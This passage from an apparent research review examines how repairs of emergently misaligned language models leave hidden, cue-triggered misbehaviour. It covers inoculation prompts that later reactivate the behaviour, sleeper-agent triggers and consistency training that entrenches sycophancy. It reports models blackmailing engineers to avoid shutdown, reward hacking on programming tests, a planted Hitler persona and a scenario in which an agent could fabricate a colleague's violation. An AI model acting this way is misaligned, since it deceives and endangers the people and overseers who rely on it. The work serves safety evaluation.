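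| Unlearning with NPO | Up to hours | Weights, answers to forget and examples to retain | Incomplete for the code models | Not shown with the repair results |
| Protected retraining with SafeGrad | Hours | Training data and the original model | +8.9 points on mathematics, +10.1 on law | Not shown with the repair results |
| KL penalty | Little beyond normal training | Control of training and the original model | Prevented learning of swapped arithmetic | Not tested |
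| Selected good examples | 5% more training data, plus scoring the candidates once | Control of training and several misaligned models | −1.3 points on Faroese questions | Not tested |
| BLOCK-EM | A frozen copy of the model runs throughout training | Control of training and a sparse autoencoder | −4.1% relative | Not tested |
| HyperSafe side network | 18 fine-tuned models and side networks per original | Activations while the model runs | −0.2 to −0.8 points | No dedicated test |

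## What remains after a repair that passes standard tests

A repaired model may refuse harmful requests, answer Betley's eight questions well and still misbehave in situations that neither test covers. Researchers have looked for this remaining misbehavior by writing prompts that resemble the training data, giving the model tools and a task, and training it further.

### Ten thousand good examples

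Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code until it was emergently misaligned, then trained it on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They asked each model the usual eight questions 100 times, first as written and then under a system prompt that told it to fill in a template and return its answer as a Python string. They used three random seeds throughout.

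After training on 10,000 good examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions and scored about as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, which the paper describes as ten times the rate for the plain questions. GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

The factor of ten is uncertain. Three seeds give about 2,400 answers per condition, so the factor compares roughly ten answers (0.41%) with one. The paper also gives the plain rate as 0.1% in one place and 0% in another. The evidence for the leftover is stronger, because the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 good examples, and when the good examples came from Alpaca.

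The repair still removed most of the harm. When the team trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time under the same coding prompt. If the repaired model started near that rate, the good examples removed about 98% of the misbehaviour that the coding prompt brings out. Training on good examples is worth doing, but a clean score on the eight questions doesn't show that it removed all the misbehaviour.

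### Diluting the bad data

Mixing good examples in with the bad ones left much more of the harmful behavior in place. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with the same kind of harmless conversation and, in another experiment, poisonous fish recipes with safe recipes for other dishes.

| Model and training data | Misaligned, plain questions | Misaligned, with a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
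| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 43.3% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 8.7% | Being bored on a fishing trip |

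(The last row covers one question, and the others average all eight.)

Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment when the cue was present. At 20%, there were four good examples for every bad one, a higher ratio than in the repair with 10,000 examples, yet the misalignment rate under the coding prompt was more than 50 times as high as after that repair. The order of training seems to matter a great deal. When good and bad examples are mixed, the format of a request predicts which kind of answer follows, so learning the cue lowers the training loss. A later stage with only good examples does not reward the bad behaviour.

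How often users would encounter the misbehaviour depends on what they ask:

overall rate = q · (rate with the cue) + (1 − q) · (rate without it)

where q is the share of prompts that contain the cue. For the GPT-4o model with 20% insecure code, if 30% of prompts look like code, the overall rate is about 0.3 × 22.3% + 0.7 × 0.4%, or 7%. Without any code-like prompts it stays below 0.4%. Real coding requests may offer fewer openings for malice than questions about wishes and world rule, so 7% is only illustrative. But a company that fine-tunes a model on code probably has users who write code, and they would see the cue most often.

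This concern also applies to the protection that gave Kaczér and colleagues their best overall balance, which mixes selected good examples into the training data. They measured its 1.0% misalignment rate on general questions, and the rate could be much higher on prompts that resemble the customer's data.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction, during training only, that requests or excuses the bad behaviour. If the instruction already explains the bad answers, training is less likely to make the model malicious in general. But the model may instead learn to misbehave whenever a prompt resembles the instruction.

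Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Restoring that prompt afterwards brought back misaligned answers, which is unsurprising because it tells the model to be malicious. More worryingly, the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also brought them back. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code gave misaligned answers under the truth-seeking prompt.

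Researchers also tried to inoculate GPT-4.1 against a hidden persona. The training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most runs, but putting the instruction back in the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. An instruction with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, so a developer can't find all the triggers just by listing paraphrases of the training instruction.

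Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a better way to predict them. Their inoculated Qwen2.5-7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. For each candidate prompt t, they measured

similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

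where h(q, t) is the activation just before the model starts to answer, and μ is the average activation over the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the misalignment rate was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity of wording as measured by a separate text model. For a 14-billion-weight Qwen, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51.

Kwon and colleagues chose the layer that gave the highest correlation, so these figures may be somewhat inflated, and they didn't test whether the similarity causes the misbehaviour. A developer with the weights and the training data could still use the method to score hundreds of candidate prompts with little compute and test only the most suspicious, although it can't reveal a trigger that nobody has thought of.

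Some changes to training reduce the misalignment that remains. With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave 11.6% misaligned answers after training on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples was associated with a fall in misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1%. However, training on examples with the reasoning removed gave 6.3%, so the reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement.

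### Safe in conversation, unsafe with tools

Gaps in the repair's training data can also leave misalignment behind. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and had become broadly misaligned. They then gave the models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model acts through tools.

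A developer who tested this repair only in conversation would have approved it. The cue here is a whole way of using the model, as an agent, so developers can anticipate it more easily than a phrase about the sea. It is also much more common, because companies increasingly deploy models this way.

A later Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), suggests why chat training falls short. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. When they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to these conversations, behaviour on the agentic tests improved faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

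MacDiarmid's team also found that inoculation prompting during reinforcement learning cut emergent misalignment by 75–90%. Anthropic has since begun using it to train Claude. Attempts by others to reproduce the benefit have had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose faulty tests it could pass only by cheating. With an inoculation prompt, the model learned to cheat but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. However, a group at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in its own models.

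Dubiński and colleagues think inoculation works better in Anthropic's setting because the model trains on its own answers, with reasoning, and because cheating on tests is less strongly associated with malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona. But Anthropic measured the 75–90% figure without restoring the inoculation prompt, so the figure doesn't measure how much conditional misalignment remained.

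In the earlier paper *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave maliciously only when a trigger appeared. In some cases the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts designed to make it misbehave. Dubiński's models picked up their triggers from the training data without anyone intending it, so a developer may have no reason to suspect that a trigger exists.

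### Training a model to ignore the cue

If a model behaves well without a cue, a developer could train it to give the same answers when the cue is present. This is a form of consistency training, which minimises

average of d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))

where τ₁ and τ₂ are two versions of the same prompt x, f is the model's answer or its activations, and d measures how much they differ.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried this on three inoculated models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They collected each model's answers without the inoculation prompt, then trained it to give those answers with the prompt restored. Misalignment fell to nearly zero under the restored prompt and also fell under paraphrases and indirect cues. This is the most promising result against conditional misalignment so far, but each test used only 40 answers per model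 version. Even if none of the 40 were misaligned, the true rate could be as high as 7%. The method also requires knowing a trigger to train against. Developers who used inoculation prompting know one, but those whose data accidentally contained insecure code may not.

Consistency training can also make a model worse, because it copies whatever the model already does. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven such methods to 108 models deliberately given one of four faults. Some methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are misaligned and the method picks the better-scoring of two. The misaligned share of the chosen answers rises to 36% (1 − 0.8²) if misaligned answers always score higher, and falls to 4% (0.2²) if they always score lower.

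In practice, scores were only weakly related to misalignment, and training on the model's own answers without selecting among them explained much of the improvement. The method closest to Gautam's reduced emergent misalignment in 95% of runs, by an average of 17.5 percentage points, and reduced reward hacking by 48.5 points. The main danger was sycophancy, which rose in about three-quarters of runs across the methods that generate training answers. A model that already flatters its users does so consistently, so making it more consistent doesn't reduce the flattery. In a comparison of Llama models, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base models and hardly changed in chat models.

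The repair also weakened refusals. Scores for complying with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who repaired emergent misalignment this way and retested only for emergent misalignment would miss this change.

### Training on the test or on the reasons

A repair can also pass a test because its training data resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, sabotage of research or the framing of a colleague for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant did not misbehave. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

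Having the assistant explain its ethical reasoning in the training answers then lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. However, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had also trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

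Training on advice generalised better than training on test-like scenarios. In the advice dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant discusses what to do, so the assistant is never in the dilemma itself. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result of 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did best in the audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered more than the topic. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

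In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the documents or stories were about blackmail. Similarly, Anthropic trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before fine-tuning them on examples. This reduced agentic misalignment more than fine-tuning on the examples alone, with either 1,250 or 80,000 examples.

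These studies filled gaps in safety training rather than repairing a customer's fine-tune. Anthropic also wrote the training data, built most of the tests and trained the models. But the comparison between test-like examples and advice is a useful warning for repair studies, many of which train models on refusals of harmful requests and then test them on harmful requests.

### Improvements that fade

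A repair can also weaken during later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this reinforcement learning also targeted harmlessness. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a harder test. Researchers trained one model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well and another on documents about AIs that behave badly, then trained both on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The first model did better on questions close to the documents. The two were mostly similar on more realistic conversations, and neither differed on agentic tasks from a model trained without such documents.

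Jose and Stastny found that good test results before further training can be misleading. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping to inoculate it. The model expressed this view when asked directly and held to it in debate. But once it learned to cheat on programming tasks, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

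In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. When they later fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, its behaviour outside medicine worsened far less than a comparison model's. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance may not come from the beneficial traits in particular.

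### What a test of a repaired model must include

A developer who wants to know whether a repair worked needs at least four tests beyond the usual questions and harmful requests.

**Prompts that resemble the training data.** The developer can take the subjects, templates, system prompts and answer formats from the data and combine them with the usual questions. The original model should face the same prompts, ideally alongside a version trained on harmless data of the same form, because some cues would make any model misbehave. If a cue produces misaligned answers at rate r, the number of independent answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

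n = log(0.05) / log(1 − r)

The value of n is 12 for the 22.3% that remained after dilution and about 730 for the 0.41% that remained after 10,000 good examples. A developer who can sample 800 answers would probably do better to try 20 cues with 40 answers each than to try one cue 800 times. Forty answers would almost certainly reveal a leftover of 22.3%, but would have only a 15% chance of revealing one of 0.41%.

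**Agentic tasks** have to give the model both a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. In one of Jose and Stastny's scenarios, an AI trading assistant learns from emails that its firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it has the chance to fabricate a violation.

The developer can fine-tune a copy of the repaired model on ordinary, benign data, such as a customer might use, and rerun all the tests. Good and bad examples in such experiments should have similar lengths, because *An Emergent Mirage* traced much of the almost immediate re-alignment it reported to a difference in answer length.

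Some of the harmless requests should also contain the cues, because a model that had learned to refuse anything resembling code would pass the first test but be useless to a programmer.

Repair studies usually omit most of this. The main results for RESTA, Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE, IRR and TRACE are answers to harmful requests and scores on the customer's task, measured right after the repair. They don't include agentic tasks or another round of ordinary training. Glass and colleagues did put edited models through ordinary training, but those models hadn't been edited to restore refusals.

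Studies of emergent misalignment also rely heavily on questions without cues. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) re-aligned Qwen2.5-14B across 144 combinations of bad and good training data, and most combinations showed low misalignment on a broad set of questions. This is good evidence that re-alignment works for ordinary questions, but Dubiński's repaired GPT-4o would also have passed such a test.

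Harmless requests are the easiest missing tests to add, because public sets such as XSTest already exist. Finding the right cues is harder for anyone who lacks the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest making standard tests as broad as possible, but doubt this would reliably catch unknown triggers. The developer who ran the fine-tuning is in the best position to look for them, and could help later users by publishing a description of the training data with the model.
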